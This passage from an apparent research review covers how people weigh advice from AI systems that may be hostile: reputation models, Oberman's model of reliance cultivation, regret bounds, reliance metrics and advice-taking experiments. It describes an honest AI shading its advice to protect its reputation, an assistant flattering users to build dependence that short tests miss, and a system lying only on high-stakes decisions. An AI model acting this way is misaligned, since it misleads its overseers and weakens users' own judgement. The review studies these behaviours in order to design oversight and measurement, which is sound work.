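In both models, the good advisor always tells the truth. Morris asked what happens if the good advisor also cares about her reputation. His example is a social scientist who opposes racism but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address it. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will give less weight to her advice on other matters. She may therefore recommend a policy she believes is wrong so that he will listen to her later.

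In Morris's model, a decision maker consults the same advisor twice. A good advisor wants the same outcome as he does, while a bad one always pushes in the same direction, whatever the facts. The good advisor values her reputation only because she wants her later advice to influence him.

The engineer again faces a system that is either hostile and always calls lines safe, or honest and right 90% of the time. Half of all lines are safe, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is honest. If it says "unsafe", she can be sure it is honest, even if it turns out to be wrong about the line. If it says "safe" and is wrong, her estimate falls to 29%. If it says "safe" and is right, her estimate still falls slightly, to 78%, because a hostile system would have been even more likely to say so. An honest system that wants her to listen later therefore has a reason to call a safe line unsafe.

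She will realise this, which makes "unsafe" less informative and less reassuring. Morris proves that the advisor's first piece of advice conveys no information if the later decision matters enough compared with the present one. However, the advice is only certain to be completely uninformative when the present decision is relatively unimportant. Keeping a record also has benefits that may outweigh the harm, since it can make bad advisors lie less and help the decision maker tell good advisors from bad ones.

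The result depends on the bad advisor having a known, one-sided bias. If the bad advisor is instead Sobel's enemy, who wants the decision maker to be wrong in either direction, a good advisor loses no reputation by telling the truth. Morris adds that the problem can disappear if the advisor knows the facts for certain or can later prove what she knew. It is also less likely if she values telling the truth for its own sake. An overseer who punishes every answer that a misaligned system might have given should therefore expect an honest system that cares about the overseer's trust to avoid those answers too.

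An honest advisor can also lose trust whether it changes its advice or sticks to it. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) models an advisor that gathers evidence over several rounds about a fact that never changes. In the model, someone with information of her own may reject advice that suddenly changes, because the advisor seems not to know the answer, and also advice that never changes, because the advisor seems biased.

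### When use deepens reliance

The advisors discussed so far had to earn trust from someone who was watching their record. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies a person whose reliance grows by habit. Someone might start by checking an assistant's driving directions, stop checking because the directions are usually right, and a year later be unable to find the way alone. The advisor in this model only tries to maximize its user's approval and needs no hostile goal.

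Oberman defines reliance as the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round it changes as follows:

next reliance = (1 − δ) × reliance + η × (1 − reliance)

Here δ is how fast reliance fades, and η is how strongly the advisor's latest message builds it. In each round the advisor can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that flatters the user or otherwise encourages dependence. Oberman calls the second choice cultivation. It lowers the advisor's approval by c in that round. But users who rely on the advisor question it less and rate it more highly, so it receives extra approval of α × reliance in every round.

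Cultivation is therefore an investment, and whether it pays depends on the advisor's patience, γ, which is how much it values approval in the next round relative to approval now. It pays when

γ > c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

In Oberman's main example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, so the patience threshold is about 0.91. An advisor with a patience of 0.95 will therefore cultivate if the relationship lasts long enough. Its first cultivating message lowers its payoff by 0.1 and adds 0.01 of approval in each later round. In a 15-round session, the extra approval from the 14 later rounds is worth 0.097 after discounting, so the advisor just gives helpful answers. A sixteenth round raises this to 0.102, which makes cultivation worthwhile.

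The exact number comes from values Oberman chose, not from measurements of real assistants. But the same system with the same goal can behave well in short sessions and cultivate reliance in long ones, so a test that uses only short conversations could miss the problem. In a relationship with no end, the advisor in this example would keep cultivating reliance until it reached about 47%. With a patience of 0.99, it would continue to about 90%.

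Checking at launch that people don't rely much on the advisor wouldn't prevent this, because the advisor's messages change how much people rely on it. Checking messages one at a time wouldn't prevent it either, because a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway.

A cap on reliance works better if the advisor can't raise it. For example, an organisation might require staff to make most decisions unaided. Oberman proves that a cap limits how much control a person can lose from then on. It doesn't remove the advisor's incentive to cultivate trust below the cap, and it can't undo earlier harm. In one of his examples, the world can fall into a permanent bad state. If the cap is 5% and the advisor pushes towards that state in every round, the chance of avoiding it for 50 rounds is 8%.

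The other safeguard he studies is a reset, which returns reliance to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds. If the resets come often enough, the advisor never has time to benefit from cultivating trust. But a reset doesn't limit influence within a session, which can be large if the person arrives already trusting the advisor. It also doesn't reverse past harm or restore skills that the person has lost through disuse.

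Even if a company erases an assistant's memory of a user, the user's habit of following the assistant remains. Erasing the memory would also do little against a system that lies whenever the stakes are high, since the system may be able to infer the stakes from the question itself.

The person in Oberman's model never considers how good the advice has been, which makes the model a worst case. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who is given an odd route, guesses that there is traffic ahead and chooses another way.

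### Guarantees that hold for any advisor

A branch of machine learning theory called prediction with expert advice offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the advisors' motives. The judge starts by giving every expert the same weight. For each decision, she picks one at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows its recommendation. Once she learns the right answer, she applies a fixed percentage cut to the weight of every expert that was wrong.

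Her regret is how much more she loses in total than the best single expert, which she can identify only in hindsight. If each decision costs her between 0 and 1, and she chooses the percentage well, her expected regret over T decisions with N experts is at most

√(T × ln N / 2)

The proof compares her losses with the experts' total weight. Whenever she is likely to be wrong, experts with a large share of the weight are wrong, so the total falls quickly. But the total can't fall below the weight of the best expert, which shrinks only when that expert is wrong. She therefore can't be wrong much more often than the best expert.

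The engineer can count herself as one expert and the system as the other. Over 1,000 equally important decisions, her expected regret is then at most about 19 mistakes. She should do at most that much worse than she would have alone, however the system times its lies, and at most that much worse than the system if it turns out to be honest and better than she is. She has to choose randomly whom to follow, because an enemy that knew her choice in advance could make her wrong every time.

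The best single expert may still be a poor standard when the system lies only on large decisions. She can improve the standard by adding a third "expert", the rule of following the system on small decisions and trusting herself on large ones. This raises the limit on regret only from 19 to 23, but she has to think of the rule beforehand.

The guarantee requires losses to have a known upper limit, and the regret it allows grows in proportion to that limit. For the eleven decisions described earlier, the largest of which was worth 20 units, the formula allows a regret of 39 units, more than the 30 at stake in total. A version that accounts for the size of each decision lowers this to about 12, nearly as much as she lost by trusting the system on the eleventh question. The method works by spreading a small number of extra mistakes over many decisions, so it offers little protection when one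 mistake could be disastrous.

The standard regret calculation also compares the engineer only with experts facing the same decisions she faced. If following bad advice damages her grid, every later decision may be harder, but the experts are judged on those same harder decisions. The calculation would therefore leave out much of the harm in Oberman's example of a world that can fall permanently into a bad state.

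The judge also needs feedback. If she sees how her chosen plan worked but not how the alternative would have done, similar methods still work, but the limit over 1,000 decisions rises from 19 to about 53. If she never finds out whether the advice was right, the weights never change, and after 1,000 decisions she is still choosing between herself and the system by coin toss.

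## How calibrated reliance is measured

Experiments can show whether people give advice the weight it deserves, but the results depend partly on how researchers measure reliance, and they have no agreed method. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance. Some common measures give the same score to people who can recognise bad advice and people who can't.

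### Weight of advice

The weight of advice can't be calculated when the advice equals the judge's first estimate. If the engineer and the system both say 100 megawatts, the formula divides by zero, so researchers have to drop the case, even though the agreement may have made her more confident. Advice close to her first estimate can also produce extreme weights. If the system says 101, the weight is 3 if she settles on 103 and −2 if she settles on 98. A 3-megawatt slip in her final estimate changes the weight by 3 when the advice is 1 megawatt from her first estimate, but by less than 0.08 when it is 40 away.

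Researchers usually truncate weights outside the range from 0 to 1, counting anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, found that this can create patterns that aren't in the data. Their 89 participants used a slider to estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a display, saw a computer's recommendation, and answered again. About 26% of the weights fell outside the range, probably because people can't place a slider exactly and many recommendations were close to their first answers. After truncation, the weights had peaks at 0 and 1 that the raw weights lacked, as if people often ignored the advice or adopted it outright. In an earlier study by Soll and Larrick, only 4.6% of weights fell outside the range, so the peaks in that study were probably mostly real.

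Love and colleagues suggest plotting how far a person moved against how far away the advice was, and using the slope of the best-fitting line. Suppose the engineer moves 3 megawatts towards advice that is 1 megawatt away, and 12 towards advice that is 40 away. Her average weight is 1.65, or 0.65 after truncation. A line fitted through the origin has a slope of 0.30, because the larger gap counts for much more in the fit.

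The slope is a better summary for an honest advisor, but it can mislead when the advisor might be hostile. A careful judge then gives distant advice less weight, so her responses don't follow a straight line, and the plot is more informative than any single number taken from it. For example, if she moves 5 megawatts towards advice that is 10 megawatts away and ignores advice that is 60 megawatts away, the slope is 0.01, although she gave the nearby advice a weight of 0.50.

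An average weight can also hide how people respond to individual questions. A judge who ignores advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30% has an average weight of 0.30, the same as one who always moves 30% of the way. But always moving part of the way can be more accurate. If the engineer and an honest advisor each have an error standard deviation of 10 megawatts, always moving 30% of the way cuts her mean squared error from 100 to 58. Adopting the advice on a random 30% of questions leaves it at 100, because she replaces her own estimate with one that is no more accurate.

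In the activation-integration model from *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022), a person first decides whether to use the advice at all (activation) and then how far to move their answer (integration). Participants placed paintings in art periods, recognised cities, detected sarcasm and guessed incomes, answering on a slider that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other. A response counted as activated if it moved by at least 3.5% of the slider's length, the width of its knob. Between 34% and 54.5% of responses met this threshold, depending on the experiment.

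The participants all got the same advice, but some were told it came from other people and some that it came from an AI system. The label affected how often they changed their answers, but when they did change them, they used the advice in much the same way whatever its label. An average weight would have combined whether they changed their answers with how they used the advice when they did. But the method needs a threshold for what counts as a change, so someone who fully adopts advice very close to her first answer will count as having ignored it.

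### Agreement and switching

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final decisions that match the advice. It is a poor measure of reliance because people often agree with advice they haven't used. Suppose the engineer is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, the system is right on 80%, and their mistakes are independent. If she never looks at its advice, she will still agree with it 62% of the time.

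The switch fraction avoids this by leaving out the questions on which the judge and the advisor agreed from the start:

switch fraction = (times she switched to the advisor's answer) / (times her first answer differed from the advisor's)

This requires participants to give a first answer before they see the AI's advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people in many real jobs see the AI's recommendation before forming their own view, and that someone who has already committed to an answer may stick to it. Asking for a first answer may therefore change the reliance researchers want to measure.

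Neither fraction depends on whether the advice was right. Accuracy does, but it doesn't show how the judge reached her score. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) note in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that a team's accuracy can rise because people adopt correct advice more often or because they get better at telling it from incorrect advice. The rate of following advice doesn't show whether people follow it when it is right. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, a system is right on seven of ten yes-or-no questions and a person follows it on seven. Her accuracy could range from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven she chose.

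### Relying on the AI and on oneself

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of ratios that take correctness into account. Relative AI reliance covers the questions on which the judge was wrong at first and the advice was right:

relative AI reliance = (times she switched to the right answer) / (times she was wrong and the advice was right)

Relative self-reliance covers the reverse:

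relative self-reliance = (times she kept her right answer) / (times she was right and the advice was wrong)

A perfect judge scores 100% on both AI reliance and self-reliance. Researchers need to report the two together, because a judge who always switches to the AI's answer has perfect AI reliance but no self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples led to higher AI reliance than explanations listing important features, but to lower self-reliance than no explanation. Either result alone would have given the wrong impression of the examples' effect.

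The ratios are also easy to misread. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI system's help. When the advice came without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. This means people switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong, so they were reluctant to switch and had almost no ability to tell when they should. Schemmer and colleagues, however, took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

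If a judge switches to the AI's advice at random, the AI-reliance and self-reliance ratios add up to 100%, so any excess over 100% is a simple measure of how well the judge tells good advice from bad. With explanations, AI reliance rose to 39% and self-reliance fell slightly to 69%, which increased the excess from about 1 percentage point to 8.

Even a large excess doesn't prove that a judge can assess advice, because she may switch whenever she feels unsure of her own answer, and she is more likely to feel unsure when she is wrong. The ratios also depend on outcomes she couldn't have foreseen. For example, an engineer who rightly follows every answer from an honest system, because she can't tell which few are wrong, has a relative self-reliance of zero.

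### Signal detection

Psychologists have long used signal detection theory to study how well people distinguish a signal from noise, and it applies equally well to distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice. Its main measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is

d′ = z(share of correct advice followed) − z(share of incorrect advice followed)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 1.64 and 20% becomes −0.84.

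Suppose an advisor is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. Ruth follows 80% of its advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. Karl follows 95% of the correct advice and 20% of the incorrect advice.

| | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 80% | 95% |
| Incorrect advice followed | 80% | 20% |
| All advice followed | 80% | 80% |
| Final decisions that are right | 68% | 92% |
| d′ | 0 | 2.5 |

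Ruth isn't well calibrated just because her overall rate of following advice matches the advisor's accuracy. She would have been right 80% of the time if she had followed all the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that a judge who can't tell correct advice from incorrect advice can't expect to beat an AI system that is right more than half the time, and that such a judge does worse the more often she overrides it.

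They also propose a score for the quality of reliance, which measures where a judge's accuracy falls between the worst and best possible for someone who follows advice as often as she does. Karl scores 0.80 and Ruth 0.20. However, a judge who followed the same advisor on a random half of questions would score 0.50 while discriminating no better than Ruth. The advantage of d′ is that it is zero for both Ruth and this judge.

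Signal detection theory also measures the ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) separately from a general willingness to follow advice. A warning that made Karl reject more advice, good and bad alike, could leave his d′ unchanged, while an aid that improved his judgement would raise it.

The measure has two weaknesses here. One is that agreement can again be mistaken for reliance. The engineer who never looks at the advice "follows" 70% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones because she is often right, which gives her a d′ of 1.05. Researchers can avoid this by using only the questions on which her first answer differed from the advice. The other weakness is that d′ becomes infinite if a judge rejects every wrong answer. A common fix is to add half a case to the count, but this strongly affects the result when wrong answers are rare. If Karl had rejected all the wrong answers, his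 d′ would be about 2.6 if there were two of them and 3.6 if there were twenty.

### What poor reliance costs

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures reliance by how much worse the judge does than an ideal judge would. The ideal judge sees the same information, knows how often the judge and the system are each right in each kind of case, and chooses between their answers.

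Suppose the engineer and the system disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. On 60 of them the weather is calm, and the system is right 90% of the time. The other 40 involve storms, and the system is right only 30% of the time. The engineer would get 66 answers right if she always followed the system and 34 if she always trusted herself. The better of these, 66, is the baseline. The ideal judge follows the system in calm weather and trusts herself in storms, which gives 82. Using the advice selectively can gain the engineer at most 16 more right answers than the baseline.

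In fact she follows the system on 55 of the calm questions and 15 of the stormy ones, and gets 72 right. She followed it 70 times, when the ideal number was 60. The best she could have done while following it 70 times is 78, by including all the calm questions. The two kinds of loss are

reliance loss = (82 − 78) / 16 = 0.25

discrimination loss = (78 − 72) / 16 = 0.375

She lost 4 answers by following the system too often and another 6 by following it on the wrong questions. Telling her to trust it less would at best recover the 4. To recover the 6, she would need to learn that the system does badly in storms.

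Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school entrance exam questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the system too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the system more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

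The size of that loss is uncertain because the ideal score is hard to estimate. If every question is different, the data contain only one outcome for each, and an ideal judge fitted to those outcomes in effect knows all the answers. Guo and colleagues got a more cautious estimate by grouping similar questions, and reached the same conclusions. Their method also works poorly when one source is nearly always better, because both losses are measured as fractions of the possible gain, which is then close to zero. It covers only choices between two answers, so it doesn't apply to an engineer who settles on a number in between. A discrimination loss could also come from her misjudging either the system or herself.

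### Allowing for a hostile advisor

The standard has to change if the advisor might not be honest. Bednarik and Schultze's formula gives a best weight of 0.50 for an honest advisor who is as skilled as the judge. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of a 60-megawatt lie reduced the best weight to 0.26. A researcher who used 0.50 as the standard there would wrongly conclude that a judge who gave the advice a weight of 0.26 was too stubborn.

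The same mistake is possible with yes-or-no advice. The engineer who was right 70% of the time on her own did best to keep her answers when there was a 40% chance that the system was hostile. But if an experimenter looks only at participants in her position who got an honest advisor, which is right 90% of the time, they will seem to have lost 20 percentage points of accuracy by keeping their own answers. The ideal judge must start with the same chance of hostility as the participant and revise it using the same evidence.

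Calibrated reliance is also harder to measure if the advisor adapts to the judge. Guo and colleagues calculate the ideal score from a fixed record of advice and outcomes. A hostile advisor that expected an ideal judge would have lied on different questions, so the record can't be used to work out how well such a judge would have done. Researchers could instead fix the advisor's strategy beforehand, or compare the judge with a rule that still works when the advisor knows it, such as Dworczak and Smolin's.

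When an advisor might be adversarial, incorrect advice can be an honest mistake or a lie, and a judge may be good at spotting only one of them. If she rejects 80% of mistakes and 10% of lies, and there are nine mistakes for every lie, she rejects 73% of incorrect advice overall. That rate would look reassuring but be almost useless for predicting how she would handle deception.

Accuracy can also rank judges in the wrong order when some decisions matter more than others. Suppose 95 decisions are worth 1 unit each and 5 are worth 20, and the system tells the truth on the small ones and lies on the large ones. A judge who always follows it is right 95% of the time but earns only 95 of the 195 units. A judge who ignores it and is right 70% of the time earns 136.5 on average. The method of Guo and colleagues can handle this because it accounts for what each decision is worth, whereas researchers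 have to calculate switch fractions, the two reliance ratios and d′ separately for small and large decisions.

### Why half the advice shouldn't be lies

Rare lies are hard to study because an experiment contains so few of them. If 1% of advice is a lie, a participant who makes 100 decisions has a 37% chance of never seeing one. To estimate how often people follow lies to within about 10 percentage points, a researcher needs roughly 100 lies, and so about 10,000 decisions. The researcher needs more if each participant makes many decisions, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. A participant who has rejected ten lies out of ten could still follow as many as 26% of lies in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level.

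A test can include many more lies to address this, but its results can then be a poor guide to ordinary use. Suppose half the advice in a test is lies and the other half is correct. A judge follows 90% of the honest advice and 20% of the lies. She is right 85% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who accepts everything. When she rejects advice, it is a lie 89% of the time.

If she behaves the same way when only 1% of advice is a lie, then out of 10,000 pieces of advice she will reject 80 lies and 990 honest answers, so only about 7% of the advice she rejects will be lies. She will be right 90% of the time, whereas someone who accepts everything will be right 99% of the time. If every decision matters equally, she will therefore do worse than that person, even though she did so well in the test.

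She may also, rightly, change her behaviour when lies become rare. Her d′ in the test was about 2.1. An ideal judge with that d′ follows 14% of lies when half the advice is a lie, but 86% when 1% is, because most advice that looks slightly suspicious is honest when lies are rare. A researcher who knew only the result of the first test could badly underestimate what share of lies she would follow in practice.

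High stakes can justify strong suspicion even when lies are rare. If acting on a lie does 99 times as much harm as rejecting honest advice, an ideal judge facing 1% lies should be as suspicious as one facing 50% lies and equally harmful errors. A test with frequent lies may therefore be a reasonable model of rare but disastrous deception, provided users of the real system know the stakes and act accordingly. Experimenters could check whether people adjust to the stakes by varying the rate of lying and the penalties for errors across groups.

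The same problem arises with honest errors. The AI system that Schemmer and colleagues used was right about 86% of hotel reviews, but they chose equal numbers of reviews that it got right and wrong. Someone who accepted all its advice would have scored 50% in their experiment and about 86% on reviews like those used to test the system. Their participants scored 54% to 56% with its help, which was slightly better than blind acceptance, but they would probably have done much worse than blind acceptance in ordinary use.

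### Asking people instead

Questionnaires are cheaper than any of these methods but are a weak substitute for them. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used questionnaires alongside measures of behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Love and colleagues cite other experiments in which ratings of trust and actual reliance diverged, including one whose researchers called the result a "trust reliance paradox".

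A better questionnaire might strengthen the correlation, but a single rating of a system still couldn't capture discrimination. Ruth and Karl, for example, follow the same amount of advice and might give the advisor the same rating. Raees and Papangelis add that people can rate a system highly merely because it agrees with them.

Questions are more useful for finding out why a judge discounts advice. A judge who gives advice a weight of 0.26 may be allowing for lies, but the same weight is right for an honest advisor whose error variance is 2.8 times hers, so her behaviour may not reveal her reason. An experimenter can ask her how likely she thinks it is that the advisor is trying to mislead her, preferably before she sees the outcome.

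### What a study should report

A study of reliance on a possibly hostile advisor should give readers enough to recalculate the results for a different rate of lying or different stakes. That requires:

- the chance of hostility, what the experimenters told participants about it, and what feedback they gave
- how often people followed correct advice, honest mistakes and lies, with the number of cases of each and separate figures for large and small decisions
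- how often people switched when their first answer differed from the advice, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong
- for numerical advice, the full spread of weights, the share of answers that didn't move, a plot of movement against distance, and the treatment of cases where the advice was close to the first estimate
- what participants earned, compared with ignoring all the advice, following all of it, and judging ideally with the same information
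- participants' own estimates of the chance that the advisor was hostile, recorded as the experiment went on

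## Experiments with honest advisors: discounting and reputation

Most experiments on advice involve honest advisors, so they provide a baseline for studies of hostile advice. Bailey and colleagues combined 346 measurements of the weight of advice from 129 separate samples, with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way from their first estimate to the advice. That is more than the 30% researchers often quote, but less than the 50% that would give both estimates equal weight. The true average may be a little lower, because Bailey and colleagues couldn't rule out that some studies with low weights had gone unpublished.

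### Described quality and actual quality

The description of the advisor had the clearest effect. People moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose descriptions suggested poor advice, such as novices. They moved 37% towards advisors with neutral descriptions, such as other participants in the experiment, and 48% towards experts or the average of many earlier answers. The difference between poor and neutral advisors is less certain than the rest, because Bailey and colleagues found it in one analysis but elsewhere treat the two figures as the same.

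They conclude that people respond to how good an advisor seems and not to how good it is. The evidence that actual quality has no influence is weak. Accurate advice did get more weight when they tested accuracy alone, and they then left accuracy out of the analysis comparing the different influences because they could establish it for only 35% of the measurements.

There is better evidence that the description of an advisor can change people's behaviour. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, describe an experiment by Harvey and Fischer in which judges relied more on advisors with more experience, although the advice was identical.

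The usual weights do more harm with some advisors than with others. The table applies Bednarik and Schultze's reasoning to three imaginary honest advisors, assuming their descriptions are true. The last two columns show how much of the judge's error variance remains after she takes the advice.

| Advisor's typical miss | Best weight | Weight people give | Error left at that weight | Error left at the best weight |
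|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the judge's (described as poor) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 87% | 80% |
| Same as the judge's (described neutrally) | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53% | 50% |
| Half the judge's (described as good) | 0.80 | 0.48 | 33% | 20% |

The judge loses very little by discounting an advisor as good as herself. She loses more with the good advisor, because she raises the weight she gives the advice by far too little. She also lowers it too little for the poor advisor.

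When the advisor's description was neutral, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on matters of opinion or uncertain forecasts. Bailey and colleagues found no effect of the judge's age or gender, or of how individualistic the judge's country was, though few of the studies included children or people over 65.

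An advisor's confidence increases its influence, but looking trustworthy does not always do so. In *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, Van der Biest, Verschooren and colleagues (2025) asked 199 people which way a cloud of dots was moving. Animated faces gave advice by saying "left" or "right". Some had features that people tend to trust, and others had features that people tend to distrust. Participants agreed with both kinds of face about equally often, even on hard questions. An earlier study had found that such faces influenced choices based on personal preference, so looks may matter less when a question has a right answer.

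### Why people discount honest advice

Yaniv (2012) describes a common explanation, that people know their own thoughts but not anyone else's. The engineer can remember the hot afternoon last summer that made her choose 100 megawatts, but she sees only the system's answer of 140, not the reasons for it. This fits the finding that people take more advice on hard questions and unfamiliar subjects, where they have fewer reasons of their own.

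Another explanation is anchoring, in which the engineer starts from 100, moves upwards until she reaches a figure that seems acceptable, and stops too soon. She may also believe that she is better at this than most people. Pálfi and colleagues note that several of these explanations could operate at once.

Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, tested whether people fail to average because they don't see its value. Some participants revised their own estimates after receiving advice, while others combined two estimates from other people. Both groups received the same feedback on the estimates' accuracy. Participants combining others' estimates tended to average them, but those revising their own often ignored the advice. Soll and Mannes then compared two explanations for the extra weight people gave their own estimates, access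 to reasons and belief in one's own superiority, and found that neither accounted for it adequately.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested the importance of reasons more directly in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. In four experiments, people gave an opinion, saw another participant's opinion and could then revise their own. On some questions, the experimenters secretly swapped the labels, presenting the participant's own opinion as the advice and a different opinion as the participant's own.

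On these questions, participants favoured whichever opinion they believed was theirs, even though the "advice" was the answer they had actually reasoned their way to. If people favoured their own opinions because they remembered good reasons for them, they should have favoured the "advice". Anchoring on the first answer that came to mind would also have favoured the "advice", although a participant could have anchored afresh on the number she saw under her own name. People might still have invented reasons for an opinion once they thought it was theirs, so the swap is stronger evidence against the influence of their original reasons than against the influence of reasons in general.

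The label alone therefore seems to account for much of the discounting. The reason is still unclear, but one possibility is that people have learned to be cautious because some advisors lie.

### Reputations are easier to lose than to gain

In a single meeting, a judge usually has only a description of the advisor to go on, but over many questions with feedback, she can form her own view. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how judges weighted advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. Reputations formed quickly. According to Pálfi and colleagues, judges randomly paired with a poor advisor gave its advice a weight of 0.26, while those paired with a good advisor gave it 0.52.

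Yaniv and Kleinberger also changed the quality of the advice partway through. Some judges began with an accurate advisor and others with an inaccurate one, and then both groups received advice of average quality. Judges whose advisor got worse lowered the weight they gave the advice by more than judges whose advisor got better raised it. Yaniv and Kleinberger concluded that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

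Love and colleagues found something similar in their experiment on proportions of blue and orange. The computer's recommendations began within 1.5 percentage points of the truth, then for 20 trials fell anywhere within 10 points, and then became as accurate as before. Participants saw the right answer after each trial. The average weight they gave the recommendations was 0.57 in the first phase, 0.32 in the second and 0.46 in the third. By the third phase they had become slightly better at the task, which might have justified relying a little less on the computer, but their lost trust made their final answers less accurate than in the first phase.

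The formula for honest advice gives best weights of roughly 0.95, 0.3 and 0.95 for the three phases. Participants therefore gave poor recommendations about the right weight but gave good ones far too little. In the first phase, their final answers were off by 1.58 points on average, while copying the computer would have reduced the error to 0.75.

Bailey and colleagues mention that the asymmetry may arise because people give more weight to the risk of bad advice than to the chance of good advice. Love and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. A single large miss forces someone to abandon the belief that an advisor's recommendations always fall close to the truth, but a hit gives no such reason to abandon the belief that they are erratic, because an erratic advisor is sometimes right by luck.

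The numbers from their experiment show how large this effect could be. Suppose a judge knows that a system never changes and is either accurate to within 1.5 points or erratic to within 10. One miss of 5 points proves that it is erratic. A recommendation within 1.5 points is much weaker evidence that it is accurate, because an erratic system produces one 15% of the time. If the judge was 1% sure at first that the system was accurate, she would need five recommendations this accurate in a row to become 99% sure. It is therefore reasonable for her to lose trust faster than she gains it. But participants in the third phase saw more than five and still didn't return to their earlier level of trust. The possibility that a system that has failed once might fail again could justify some of their remaining caution.

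Quick punishment helps against a hostile advisor only after it has misled the judge. On the first trial of the erratic phase, participants who had seen a long run of good recommendations received one that was often far off, with no feedback yet to expose it. Their average weight on the advice fell from 0.59 on the previous trial to 0.50, a barely significant drop. An overseer who reacted the same way to her system's first lie would move her estimate halfway towards it.

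### When agreement stands in for accuracy

Overseers often don't find out whether advice was right. The engineer may never learn a line's true capacity if the company always runs it below the limit. But she knows how often the system agrees with her, which is a sensible clue to its accuracy if the system is honest.

In the earlier yes-or-no example, an honest system that was right 90% of the time agreed with her on 66% of questions. One that is right half the time would agree on 50%. More accurate advisors agree with her more often because she is also right more often than not. But agreement is only weak evidence of an advisor's accuracy, and its strength depends on her own accuracy. If she were right only half the time, every advisor would agree with her on half the questions, and she could learn nothing from how often they agreed.

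*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which Pescetelli and Yeung found that people trust and follow advisors more when those advisors agree with them more often. The effect was particularly strong without feedback but persisted when feedback was available.

Jaquiery and Yeung then asked whether agreement also affects whom people choose to consult. They ran nine experiments and analysed data from 360 participants. Some judged which of two boxes contained more dots, without feedback. Others answered questions about the dates of historical events, with or without feedback. Each participant answered a block of questions with each of two computerised advisors and then chose between them before each new piece of advice. The table shows how often participants chose the advisor named first in each row.

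| Choice of advisor | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeable over less agreeable | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Agreeable over accurate | 46% | 51% | 17% |

The 45%, 46%, 51% and 52% could easily be chance variations around 50%. Without feedback, people preferred agreeable advisors to disagreeable ones in both tasks, but preferred accurate advisors to inaccurate ones only in the dots task. This difference between the tasks is less surprising given how often the advisors agreed with participants. In the dates task, the accurate advisor agreed only about 4 percentage points more often than the inaccurate one, or about half a question over the 15 questions with each advisor. In the dots task, the difference was about 8 points, or five questions over 60.

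Jaquiery and Yeung found that people without feedback had no clear overall preference between an agreeable advisor and an accurate one, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the agreeable one. Some participants always chose the agreeable advisor and some always chose the accurate one. With feedback, people chose the accurate advisor 83% of the time.

In the dots task, the agreeable advisor endorsed participants' answers 80% of the time, whether or not those answers were right. It was therefore right only about 63% of the time, compared with about 71% for participants on their own. In the blocks where participants could not choose their advisor, the accurate advisor raised their accuracy by about 5 percentage points and the agreeable one lowered it by about 1.

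*Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) provides evidence that people sometimes ignore agreement altogether. Its 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten, of which six or seven were green and the rest blue. Each computerised advisor was equally likely to be always right or right half the time. Participants received free advice about one ball and could then buy the same advisor's advice about another.

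When seven balls are green, an advisor that says "green" has a 58% chance of being perfect, and one that says "blue" has a 38% chance. Participants with one advisor should therefore have bought more advice only after hearing "green", but they bought it about equally often after either answer. About half didn't change their beliefs about the advisor's quality, although they generally followed its advice about the ball.

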